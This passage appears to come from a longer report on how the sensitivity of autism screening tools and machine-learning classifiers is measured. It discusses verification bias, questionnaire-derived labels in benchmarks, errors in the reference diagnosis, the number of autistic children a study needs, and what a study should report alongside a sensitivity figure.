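The recalibrated model gives probabilities closer to the true risks and leads to slightly better decisions, but a developer who ranked the two versions by any of the four combined scores would discard it. The mismatch between a model's score and the quality of its decisions can be much larger. In a simulation with the same threshold, the correct probabilities gave an accuracy of 41% and an exaggerated version gave 74%, but the exaggerated version had less than half the net benefit.

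Sensitivity also fails the first condition, because inflating every score can raise it. Van Calster and colleagues accept it as a descriptive measure if it is reported with specificity, but not as a basis for ranking classifiers. Besides net benefit, they want reports to include the AUC, a calibration plot, and a plot of the predicted probabilities for people with and without the condition.

Net benefit needs a cost ratio, and no agreed range exists for autism screening. For the ovarian model, discussions with clinicians from several countries produced thresholds from 5% to 40%, or cost ratios from 19 down to 1.5. A similar exercise for autism would be more useful than another summary score. Like expected cost, net benefit does not account for waiting lists.

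### A benchmark where the cost ratio hardly mattered

The choice of ratio doesn't always change the winner. *ASD-Bench* (Singh, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 models on 4,068 sets of answers to the AQ-10, a ten-question checklist of autistic traits. The answers came from 2,514 children, 818 adolescents and 736 adults. The models were eight types of classifier, each with default and tuned settings, and TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on artificial data tables.

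Singh and colleagues ranked the models by a penalty in which a missed case adds 10 points and a false alarm adds 2, a ratio of 5. They divided the total by the number of people, averaged it over five rounds of cross-validation, and added a term for models whose results varied between rounds. The rankings barely changed when they repeated the process with ratios from 1 to 20. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, agreement was 0.995 for adolescents, 0.996 for children and 1.000 for adults.

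One would expect this stability if the better models made fewer false positives and fewer false negatives, as LR6 did compared with LR5 and LR10. The ratio matters only when one model has higher sensitivity but lower specificity than another.

The range from 1 to 20 is also narrower than it looks. About 60% of the children's records were labeled positive, so there were two negative records for every three positive ones. At a prevalence of 1 in 31, there would be 90 negatives for every three positives, and each point of specificity would affect 45 times as many children for every autistic child. Leaving aside the small term for variability, ratios of 1 and 20 in this dataset therefore rank models as ratios of 45 and 900 would in the general population. Singh and colleagues suggest that clinics can adjust the ratio to their setting without changing which models rank highest. Their test doesn't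 support this for general screening, where plausible ratios are below 45.

Even in this dataset, the top-ranked model sometimes depended on the measure. Among children, a tuned TabTransformer (another neural network) had the highest F1, at 0.915, while TabPFN had the lowest penalty and an F1 of 0.911. The difference in F1 is two or three mistakes among about 500 children in the test set, too few to show that either model is better.

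The benchmark also shows why a ranking at a single threshold can mislead. AdaBoost, a method that combines many simple rules, classified every adult correctly, but its probabilities were off by an average of 0.30. If a clinic used a threshold of 1/11 because it considers a missed case ten times as bad as a false alarm, it could wrongly flag many people whom the model had classified correctly at a threshold of 0.5.

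### When the label is the questionnaire's own score

Ten of the 17 models reached a perfect F1 and AUC on the adults, probably because the label they predicted was a sum of the answers they were given.

The AQ-10 gives one point for each answer that suggests autistic traits, and a total of 6 or more counts as positive. Most of the adult records come from *Autism Screening Adult* (Thabtah, 2017), a public dataset collected through a screening app. A list of its variables republished by Data Science Dojo includes a total score, which the app computed automatically, and a yes-or-no label for autism. The list doesn't show how the label was assigned, but Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark checks predictions against questionnaire scores, not clinicians' diagnoses. *Compact subsets of autism screening items predict clinical diagnoses* confirms that toddler data from the same app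 were labeled from scores, with 4 or more automatically producing a positive label.

A model can learn such a label without learning anything about autism. Logistic regression only has to weight the ten answers equally and place its cut-off between 5 and 6, and both versions were among the ten perfect models. Singh and colleagues warn that the adult results probably reflect limited data rather than real diagnostic ability. They report that 148 adults remained after removing duplicates, but that is more likely the size of the test set, since it is about a fifth of the 736 adults in their own count.

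If the same rule had produced all the children's labels, logistic regression should have done nearly as well on them, but its F1 was only about 0.87 for children and between 0.76 and 0.80 for adolescents. The children's F1 may be lower because their data mix two scoring rules. The group includes one-year-olds, and if their labels follow the toddler rule, a score of 5 would be positive for a toddler and negative for an older child, so no single cut-off on the total could reproduce both labels. Singh and colleagues suggest that adolescents are harder to classify because they learn to mask their social difficulties, but inconsistent labels could have the same effect.

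*Comparison of classification algorithms for predicting autistic spectrum disorder using WEKA modeler* also reports perfect scores on such data, with an accuracy of 100% and an AUC of 1.000 for three of seven classifiers. The percentages fit a sample of 292, the number of records in Thabtah's children's dataset, *Autistic Spectrum Disorder Screening Data for Children*. One of the three classifiers is a single decision tree. A tree would have difficulty learning a sum of ten answers from so few children, but it needs only one split if the total score is among its inputs. The adult file contains a column for the total score, and if the children's file does too, the classifiers may have used it. The published results also label PPV as "sensitivity" and sensitivity as "specificity", so a reader who ranked the classifiers by the "sensitivity" column would be ranking them by PPV.

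A sensitivity of 100% on these labels means that the model flags everyone the questionnaire flags, so its sensitivity for autism is the same as the questionnaire's. In Philadelphia, the M-CHAT/F identified 38.8% of autistic toddlers. A model that reproduced its results perfectly would appear to have a sensitivity of 100% while missing 61.2% of the autistic toddlers.

The Polish test in *Compact subsets of autism screening items predict clinical diagnoses* gives some idea of how much performance can fall when real diagnoses replace questionnaire scores. Specialists had diagnosed 135 of the toddlers with autism, and the others were developing typically.

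| Four-question model | Test labels | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on New Zealand scores | Saudi scores | 91% | 91% | 0.96 |
| Trained on New Zealand scores | Polish diagnoses | 79% | 80% | 0.85 |
| Trained on Saudi scores | New Zealand scores | 90% | 83% | 0.95 |
| Trained on Saudi scores | Polish diagnoses | 74% | 85% | 0.87 |
| Trained on Polish diagnoses | Polish diagnoses | 84% | 90% | 0.91 |

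All the results use a threshold of 0.5. The New Zealand model's sensitivity fell by 12 points and the Saudi model's by 16. Differences between countries and in how families joined the studies probably account for part of the drop. The model trained on Polish diagnoses did better, but it had the advantage of learning from toddlers in the same sample. The New Zealand model had a slightly higher AUC than the Saudi model on questionnaire scores and a slightly lower one on diagnoses, though this reversal is small enough to be chance. A developer who had only questionnaire scores could not have checked which of these two models was better at detecting autism.

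## How well sensitivity itself can be measured

Measuring sensitivity requires counting both the autistic children a tool flagged and those it missed. Researchers can usually count the first group, because flagged children go on to an assessment. To find the second, they have to assess the children who screened negative or follow them for years. Gangi, Parikh and colleagues (2026) report in *Autism Screening in the First Year and Beyond* that most screening studies can't calculate sensitivity properly, because they typically assess only the children who screened positive.

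### Verification bias

Suppose a tool screens a group that includes 300 autistic children and flags 150 of them, so its sensitivity is 50%. The researchers assess every flagged child and identify all 150 autistic children among them. They don't assess the unflagged children, but worried parents or doctors bring 15 of the 150 missed children to their attention. They now know of 165 autistic children, 150 of whom the tool flagged, so they report a sensitivity of 150/165, or 91%.

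This is verification bias. If s is the true sensitivity and f is the share of missed children whom the researchers identify, the reported figure is:

apparent sensitivity = s / [s + (1 − s) × f]

A study overestimates a tool's sensitivity if it identifies every autistic child the tool flags but only some of those it misses. If the study identifies all the missed children, the estimate is correct. If it identifies none, every tool that flags at least one autistic child appears to have a sensitivity of 100%. The bias also makes tools look more alike than they are. If the study identifies 10% of the missed children, a tool with a true sensitivity of 30% appears to reach 81%, and one with 80% appears to reach 98%.

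Researchers can avoid the bias without assessing every child. If they assess a random tenth of the children who screened negative, they should again find about 15 missed children, and they can multiply by ten to estimate the total missed. They can't do that with 15 children who came forward because someone was worried, since nobody knows what share of the missed children those 15 represent.

*Meta-analysis of the Modified Checklist for Autism in Toddlers* (Aishworiya, Ma and colleagues, 2023) combined 15 studies of the M-CHAT-R/F, with 49,841 children, and found a pooled sensitivity of 82.6%. Only 780 (1.67%) of the children who screened negative had a diagnostic evaluation. Just five of the studies evaluated all the children who screened negative or a random sample of them. Most of the others evaluated only some for whom there was another concern, such as a doctor's worry or a positive result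 on a different test.

Aishworiya and colleagues found a pooled NPV of 72.5% when they left out the unassessed children and 99.7% when they assumed that none of those children was autistic. Sensitivity is the same either way, because neither method adds any missed autistic children to the count.

The NPV of 99.7% in these 15 studies means that 3 in every 1,000 children who screened negative were autistic. In Philadelphia, where researchers followed everyone's medical records, the rate was 14 in 1,000. If the Philadelphia rate applied to the 15 studies, the number of missed children would be almost five times as high and the sensitivity would be roughly 50%. That estimate may be too pessimistic, since the studies came from ten countries and autism diagnoses are rarer in some of them.

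### Pooled estimates and longer follow-up

The largest meta-analysis of the M-CHAT family gives nearly the same figure. *Sensitivity and Specificity of the Modified Checklist for Autism in Toddlers* (Wieckowski, Williams and colleagues, 2023) combined 50 studies of the original and revised checklists and found a pooled sensitivity of 83% (confidence interval 77% to 88%) and a pooled specificity of 94%. Diana Robins, who helped develop the checklist, co-wrote the paper. The two meta-analyses only weakly confirm each other, because they probably share many studies and therefore the same bias.

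The checklist's measured sensitivity was higher in studies that confirmed diagnoses around the time of screening than in those that followed children afterward. In The Transmitter's *Journal Club*, the epidemiologist Kristin Sainani notes that sensitivity was below 60% in the studies that tracked children for more than six months after a negative result. Verification bias would produce that pattern, because a longer follow-up gives missed children more time to receive a diagnosis.

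Sainani also calls the pooled figures artificial, since a test's accuracy depends on who takes it. The individual studies support this, with sensitivities ranging from 22% to 100%. In the same article, the autism researcher Roald Øien objects that most children who screen negative are counted as non-autistic without being assessed. Øien thinks the studies show that the M-CHAT is best at finding children with the most prominent autistic traits.

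The M-CHAT's predecessor, the Checklist for Autism in Toddlers (CHAT), showed the same decline. It looked promising at 18 months, but six years later researchers found that it had identified only 38% of the children with an autism diagnosis, according to *Autism screening at 18 months of age*.

### Two cohorts in routine care

The Philadelphia and Utah studies avoid the most obvious form of verification bias because they checked every child's records for later diagnoses, whatever the screening result.

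| | Philadelphia | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 25,999 | 36,233 |
| Screening visits | 16–26 months, 2011–2015 | 18 and 24 months, 2013–2016 |
| Share screened | 91% | 73% |
| Source of diagnoses | Health records up to ages 4 to 8 | Diagnosis codes after age 4¾ |
| Later diagnosed with autism | 2.2% | 1.4% |
| Sensitivity | 38.8% | 33.1% |
| PPV | 14.6% | 17.8% |

Chance can't explain the gap between these sensitivities and 83%. If autism was as common among screened children as in the whole cohort, about 520 screened children in Philadelphia and 370 in Utah were autistic. The confidence intervals would then run from about 35% to 43% in Philadelphia and from about 28% to 38% in Utah.

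These figures cover only the checklist, too. The screening program as a whole also misses every autistic child who is never screened. On the same assumption, the program flagged about 35% of all autistic children in Philadelphia and 24% in Utah. *Primary Care Autism Screening and Later Autism Diagnosis* reports that family physicians in Utah were much less likely to screen than other doctors.

Medical records also have weaknesses, and most of them would mean the true sensitivity is even lower than measured. An autistic child without a diagnosis counts as non-autistic, and autistic children who screened negative are more likely to go undiagnosed, because a positive screen can prompt the assessment that leads to a diagnosis. Mistaken diagnoses can instead make the measured sensitivity too low, because a child who screened negative and was wrongly diagnosed with autism counts as a miss.

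### Do skipped interviews explain the low figures?

Defenders of the M-CHAT can say these clinics did not use it as intended. Clinicians in Utah routinely skipped the follow-up interview, and those in Philadelphia completed it for fewer than half of the children who needed it.

Skipping the interview explains many of the false alarms but not the missed children. The interview can clear a child whom the questionnaire flagged, but it never flags one whom the questionnaire did not, so skipping it leaves sensitivity unchanged or raises it. In *Screening for Autism Spectrum Disorder in Toddlers*, the interview reduced the number of flagged toddlers from 459 to 105 and kept all 33 who later received a diagnosis, which raised the PPV from 7% to 31%.

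The Philadelphia figures fit this account. Shaughnessy reports that 9.1% of children were positive on the first questionnaire and that the interview cleared about 95% of those. But the published sensitivity and specificity imply that 5.8% of children were counted as positive at the end. Most of these children can't have been interviewed, so the researchers must have counted children without an interview as positive.

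A hurried interview might still clear an autistic child, which would lower sensitivity in Philadelphia. That can't be the main problem in Utah, where sensitivity was even lower and clinics rarely used the interview. Other departures from the instructions, such as parents rushing through the form, could have affected sensitivity in both places.

### Autism that emerges later

The second, stronger defense is that some children who receive an autism diagnosis at age 5 may have shown too few signs at 18 months for any questionnaire to detect. *Quantitative Checklist for Autism in Toddlers (Q-CHAT)* argues for screening at several ages for this reason. Guthrie and colleagues found that the M-CHAT/F was more sensitive in older toddlers and in those screened more than once. Sainani concludes that a single early screen will miss some children even if the tool is good.

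Sensitivity can refer to two different quantities. One is the share of children the tool flags among those whose autism is recognizable on the day of the screen. The other is the share it flags among all children who are diagnosed by a later age, such as 6. The first is a fairer test of the questionnaire, but the second matters more to a parent who wants to know what a negative result at 18 months means for the child's future.

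A study with short follow-up does not reliably measure sensitivity under either definition. It leaves out children whose signs emerged later, as the first definition requires, but it also leaves out children who had clear signs at 18 months and whom nobody assessed. To tell these groups apart, researchers would have to assess the children who screened negative twice, once at the time of screening and again some years later.

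### A study that looked for missed children

Gangi and colleagues came closer to this than most. They recruited 2,005 babies, nearly all in California, whose parents completed three online screeners, including the M-CHAT-R, at five ages from 6 to 24 months. Examiners who did not know the screening results assessed children by video call at 24 and 36 months. The researchers invited every child who had screened positive on any screener and also assessed 10% of those who had screened negative on all three. At 36 months, every family answered further questionnaires, and the researchers asked about outside diagnoses then and again at the end of the study.

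*Autism Screening in the First Year and Beyond* established an outcome for 1,641 children, 99 of whom were autistic. The table gives its M-CHAT-R results. The totals vary because some parents skipped a questionnaire.

| M-CHAT-R positive at | Autistic children flagged | Sensitivity | Others flagged | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 60 of 95 | 63% | 150 of 1,502 | 90% |
| 24 months | 49 of 93 | 53% | 43 of 1,479 | 97% |
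| Either age | 70 of 96 | 73% | 167 of 1,464 | 89% |
| Both ages | 39 of 91 | 43% | 26 of 1,458 | 98% |

The checklist was less sensitive at 24 months than at 18, the opposite of the age effect in Philadelphia. The difference could be chance, or it could arise because toddlers learn to do more of the things the questions ask about, so a fixed cut-off of 3 becomes stricter as they grow. Specificity rose while sensitivity fell, and the AUC hardly changed (0.77 and 0.75), as happens when a threshold moves along the same ROC curve.

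The effect is extreme in younger babies. At 6 months, before the age the checklist is meant for, it flagged 78 of the 79 autistic children but also 1,430 of the 1,436 others, so its 99% sensitivity is worthless for telling the two groups apart.

The 63% sensitivity at 18 months is well below the pooled 83% and well above the 38.8% in Philadelphia. Gangi and colleagues counted every child who scored 3 or more on the questionnaire, whatever the interview found, so 63% is the highest sensitivity the two-stage checklist could have had at that age in this sample. The families were volunteers who answered at home, and the main outcome was assessed at age 3, before some children's signs would have emerged.

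The sensitivity estimate may still be too high. For children without a video assessment, one of the questionnaires at 36 months was the M-CHAT-R itself. A parent who overlooked a child's signs at 18 months might overlook them again, and the study would then count the child as non-autistic if the other measures raised no concern either.

About 6% of the children in this sample were autistic, roughly twice the CDC's figure for 8-year-olds. This may be because worried families were more willing to take part. But if the active search found children whom ordinary health services overlook, then many autistic children are missing from the records in Philadelphia and Utah too.

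### The newest comparisons

Recent research has not settled on a figure for sensitivity. Kurmashev and Karaieva describe a 2026 review by Tsen and colleagues of six studies that compared the M-CHAT-R/F with other tools in 12,633 children. The M-CHAT-R/F's sensitivity was highly inconsistent, its PPV was persistently low, and it performed worse outside the recommended ages of 16 to 30 months. In an analysis of 165 directly assessed children from the Watch Me Grow cohort in Australia, the sensitivities and specificities of several combinations of tools ranged from 51% to 87%.

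*Early screening of childhood ASD at primary care hospitals in western China* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four tools in Chengdu. Of the 3,502 children who completed all four, 62 received an autism diagnosis. The most sensitive tool, a checklist of warning signs, had a sensitivity of 56%.

The checklist's estimated sensitivity of 56% is probably too high. Doctors sent a child for diagnosis only if at least one of the four tools was positive and a second doctor agreed, and a third of the children they referred never completed the assessment. An autistic child who passed all four tools counts as non-autistic, so the 56% is only the checklist's share of the autistic children that the four tools found together.

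The published figures also don't fit a group of 62 autistic children. The warning-sign checklist had a specificity of 98.9%, which means about 36 false alarms among the other 3,440 children. Even if the checklist had caught all 62, its PPV would have been 63%, but the paper reports 87%. The confidence interval for sensitivity, 51% to 61%, is also too narrow for 62 children. The reported PPV and the interval would both fit a group of about 400. Second doctors wanted to refer 459 children in the whole study, so the calculation may have used their suspicion as the reference standard instead of the final diagnosis.

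### When the reference diagnosis is wrong

Assessing every child would remove verification bias, but the assessments would sometimes be wrong. Fulceri and Caruso (2025) pooled studies of the standard diagnostic instruments in *Autism Diagnosis in Children and Adolescents*. The ADOS-2, in which an examiner observes the child during set activities, had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 69%. The ADI-R, a long caregiver interview, had a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 84%.

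When autism is uncommon, even rare mistakes in the reference diagnosis can distort a tool's measured sensitivity. Suppose the example tool, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, screens 3,100 children, 100 of them autistic. Specialists assess everyone, recognize all 100 and wrongly diagnose autism in 1% of the other 3,000, so they count 130 autistic children. If the tool's errors are unrelated to theirs, it flags 80 of the 100 autistic children and 3 of the 30 misdiagnosed, and its apparent sensitivity is 83/130, or 64%.

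This bias runs in the opposite direction to verification bias. Specialists who combine several instruments with their own judgment should be more accurate than the ADOS-2 alone, and they are less likely to misjudge a typically developing toddler than a child whom a clinic has already found hard to diagnose. But a study that relies on a single instrument to diagnose children who screened negative will tend to overcount the children the screener missed.

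### Girls, children of color and poorer families

Guthrie and colleagues found a lower PPV for girls in Philadelphia, which Shaughnessy gives as 7.7%, about half the overall figure. PPV falls as autism becomes rarer, so the lower figure alone can't establish that the checklist was less accurate in girls, as the announcement by Children's Hospital of Philadelphia says it was. The CDC counts about 3.4 autistic boys for every autistic girl. If that ratio held in Philadelphia, about 1% of girls were autistic, and a checklist with the same sensitivity and specificity for both sexes would have a PPV of about 7% for girls.

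The checklist had lower specificity and PPV for children of color and children from poorer households. At least according to their records, it wrongly flagged a larger share of the non-autistic children in these groups. This result is harder to explain by prevalence, because specificity doesn't depend directly on it.

Some of the children counted as false alarms may be autistic but undiagnosed. The hospital's announcement cites evidence that autistic children who are Black or Hispanic often get their diagnosis years after white children do, so a study that stops following children at ages 4 to 8 would wrongly count more of them as non-autistic. Unequal referral could have the same effect. Wallis and colleagues found that after a positive screen in the same network, doctors were less likely to refer Asian children than white children for an autism evaluation, and also less likely to refer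 children whose families spoke a language other than English at home.

This explanation fits income less well. Children from poorer neighborhoods were more likely to be referred for an autism evaluation, and clinicians were more likely to complete the follow-up interview with their parents, which should have removed false alarms. The questions may work less well for these families.

The 9% of children in Philadelphia who went unscreened were disproportionately from the same groups. A sensitivity calculated only from screened children leaves them out.

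### How many autistic children a study needs

A study with thousands of participants may still measure sensitivity poorly if few of them are autistic. Ontiveros Perez, Rios and colleagues (2026), in *Autism screening and diagnosis in children with congenital heart disease*, had M-CHAT-R/F results for 48 children who had needed heart surgery as babies. Six of the children later had an autism diagnosis, and the checklist had flagged four of them. That gives a sensitivity of 67%, with a published confidence interval from 33% to 100%. Sensitivity would have been 83% if the checklist had flagged one more of the six, and 50% if it had flagged one fewer. The researchers acknowledge that the sample was too small to establish sensitivity.

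A standard formula gives the number of autistic children a study needs, where s is the expected sensitivity:

autistic children needed = 1.96² × s × (1 − s) / margin²

For an expected sensitivity of 80%, the numbers are:

| Margin of error | Autistic children needed | Unselected children needed at a prevalence of 1 in 31 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points either way | 62 | about 1,900 |
| 5 points either way | 246 | about 7,600 |
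| 3 points either way | 683 | about 21,200 |

These numbers apply only if researchers establish the true diagnosis of every child. Few studies attempt this because, at 11.5 hours per assessment (the NHS figure from an earlier section), assessing 7,600 children would take about 87,000 hours of professional time.

Assessing a random sample of the children who screened negative costs much less than assessing all of them, but it makes the estimate of sensitivity less precise. In the opening example, the tool flagged 150 autistic children, and a random tenth of the unflagged children contained 15 more. That result is consistent with a total of about 84 to 247 missed children, so the sensitivity could be anywhere from 38% to 64%. If the researchers had assessed every child, the interval would have been about 44% to 56%.

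Sensitivity is even harder to measure for subgroups. Estimating it for girls alone with a margin of five percentage points requires 246 autistic girls, which means screening about 17,000 girls at the CDC's rate. *Modified Checklist for Autism in Toddlers in a Neonatal High-Risk Population* reports an overall sensitivity of 62.4%, with an interval from 54% to 70%. For children with structural brain damage, the estimate is 40%, with a much wider interval from 8.5% to 100%.

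### Who is in the comparison group

Children without autism affect a tool's sensitivity through its threshold. If they score close to autistic children, a developer who wants to limit false alarms must raise the threshold, and the tool then misses more autistic children.

In *A multimodal large language model for evidence-based autism spectrum disorder screening*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how much the comparison group matters. Their system, ASDchat, analyzes a five- to ten-minute video of a child playing and talking with an adult. It estimates the probability of autism and lists the moments that support or contradict it. The researchers tested it on 1,035 participants aged 3 to 18 in China, of whom 350 were autistic, 370 developing typically and 315 had other conditions, such as intellectual disability, ADHD or a hearing impairment.

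The AUCs in the table come from the paper. The last column is an estimate of sensitivity at 90% specificity, assuming the scores in each group follow bell curves with the same spread.

| Autistic participants compared with | AUC | Estimated sensitivity at 90% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Typically developing participants | 0.953 | about 86% |
| All non-autistic participants | 0.861 | about 60% |
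| Participants with other conditions | 0.719 | about 32% |

The middle result depends on whom the researchers recruited. Almost half of the non-autistic participants had another condition. If only one in ten did, the AUC would be about 0.93, because the AUC for a mixed group is roughly the average of its subgroups' AUCs, weighted by subgroup size.

In a first screen of all toddlers, the comparison group would be mostly typically developing children. If a second test is given only to those who screen positive, the children without autism are much harder to tell apart from those with it. In the Texas network described earlier, at least half of the children wrongly flagged for autism had another developmental problem. The AUC of 0.719 is therefore the more relevant figure for a second test.

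Chen and colleagues also tested ASDchat at sites that had contributed no training data, and the average AUC was 0.961. This is good evidence that the model can work at new sites, but the test included only autistic and typically developing participants, so it doesn't show how well the model would separate autism from other conditions at a new site.

Pooled figures for AI tools hide such differences. *Diagnostic accuracy of AI based models* gives a pooled sensitivity of 91.8% from ten studies that checked models against clinicians' diagnoses. The average covers 59 model evaluations, about six per study, so many of them presumably used the same people. It also doesn't show how well a model would do on a different mix of children.

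### Which autistic people the sample includes

Measured sensitivity also depends on the mix of autistic children in the sample. A tool might catch 90% of autistic children with prominent signs and 40% of those with subtle ones. Its sensitivity would be 80% in a clinic where 80% of the autistic children have prominent signs, but 60% in a community where 40% do.

*Clinical correlates of errors in machine-learning diagnostic model of autism spectrum disorder* (2025) tested how well models trained on one such group worked on another. The data were answers to the Social Responsiveness Scale, a questionnaire about autistic traits, from two groups in Taiwan. The clinical group had 1,203 autistic and 1,182 non-autistic participants, and the community group had 35 autistic and 3,297 non-autistic participants. Models had sensitivities of at least 91% when tested on the same kind of group they were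 trained on. The model trained on the community group had a sensitivity of 65% and a specificity of 95% when tested on the clinical group.

In the invented example, sensitivity is higher in the clinic, so this fall is surprising. The threshold can't be the main reason, because models trained on the clinical group caught at least 91% of the autistic people in that group with almost the same specificity. A more likely cause is that the community model had only 35 autistic people to learn from. That model's original sensitivity was also uncertain. If it had caught 32 of the 35, the confidence interval would run from about 77% to 98%.

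The autistic participants the models missed tended to have fewer behavioral symptoms, and those the community model missed also had higher IQs. The non-autistic participants the models wrongly flagged were more likely to have ADHD. The same model would look better in a sample with few autistic people who have these traits and few non-autistic people with ADHD.

### What to report with a sensitivity

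Readers can't judge a reported sensitivity without knowing how the researchers looked for missed children. Researchers should report how many children who screened negative were assessed, how those children were chosen, and how many children who screened positive never completed an assessment. They should also give the ages at screening and at the end of follow-up, since a child who screens negative and first shows signs at 4 may count as missed if follow-up continues past that age but as non-autistic if it ends earlier.

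The report should describe the reference standard, including whether the assessors knew the screening result and whether the standard was only a questionnaire score. For a two-stage tool, it should also specify whether the result includes the interview and how many families had one.

A study that reports sensitivity should also give the number of autistic children, the confidence interval, the threshold and the specificity. Readers also need to know where the autistic children came from and what conditions the non-autistic children had. Results for girls and for different ethnic and income groups are useful even when the confidence intervals are wide, as long as the study reports those intervals.

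Gangi and colleagues classified 95 children in their study as autistic at age 3. The M-CHAT-R, used at 18 months with a cut-off of 3 and without the follow-up interview, had flagged 60 of them, a sensitivity of 63% (interval about 53% to 72%). Its specificity was 90%. The families were volunteers, nearly all in California. Examiners who did not know the screening results assessed the children who had screened positive and a tenth of those who had passed every screener. For most of the rest, the researchers relied on parents' questionnaires.
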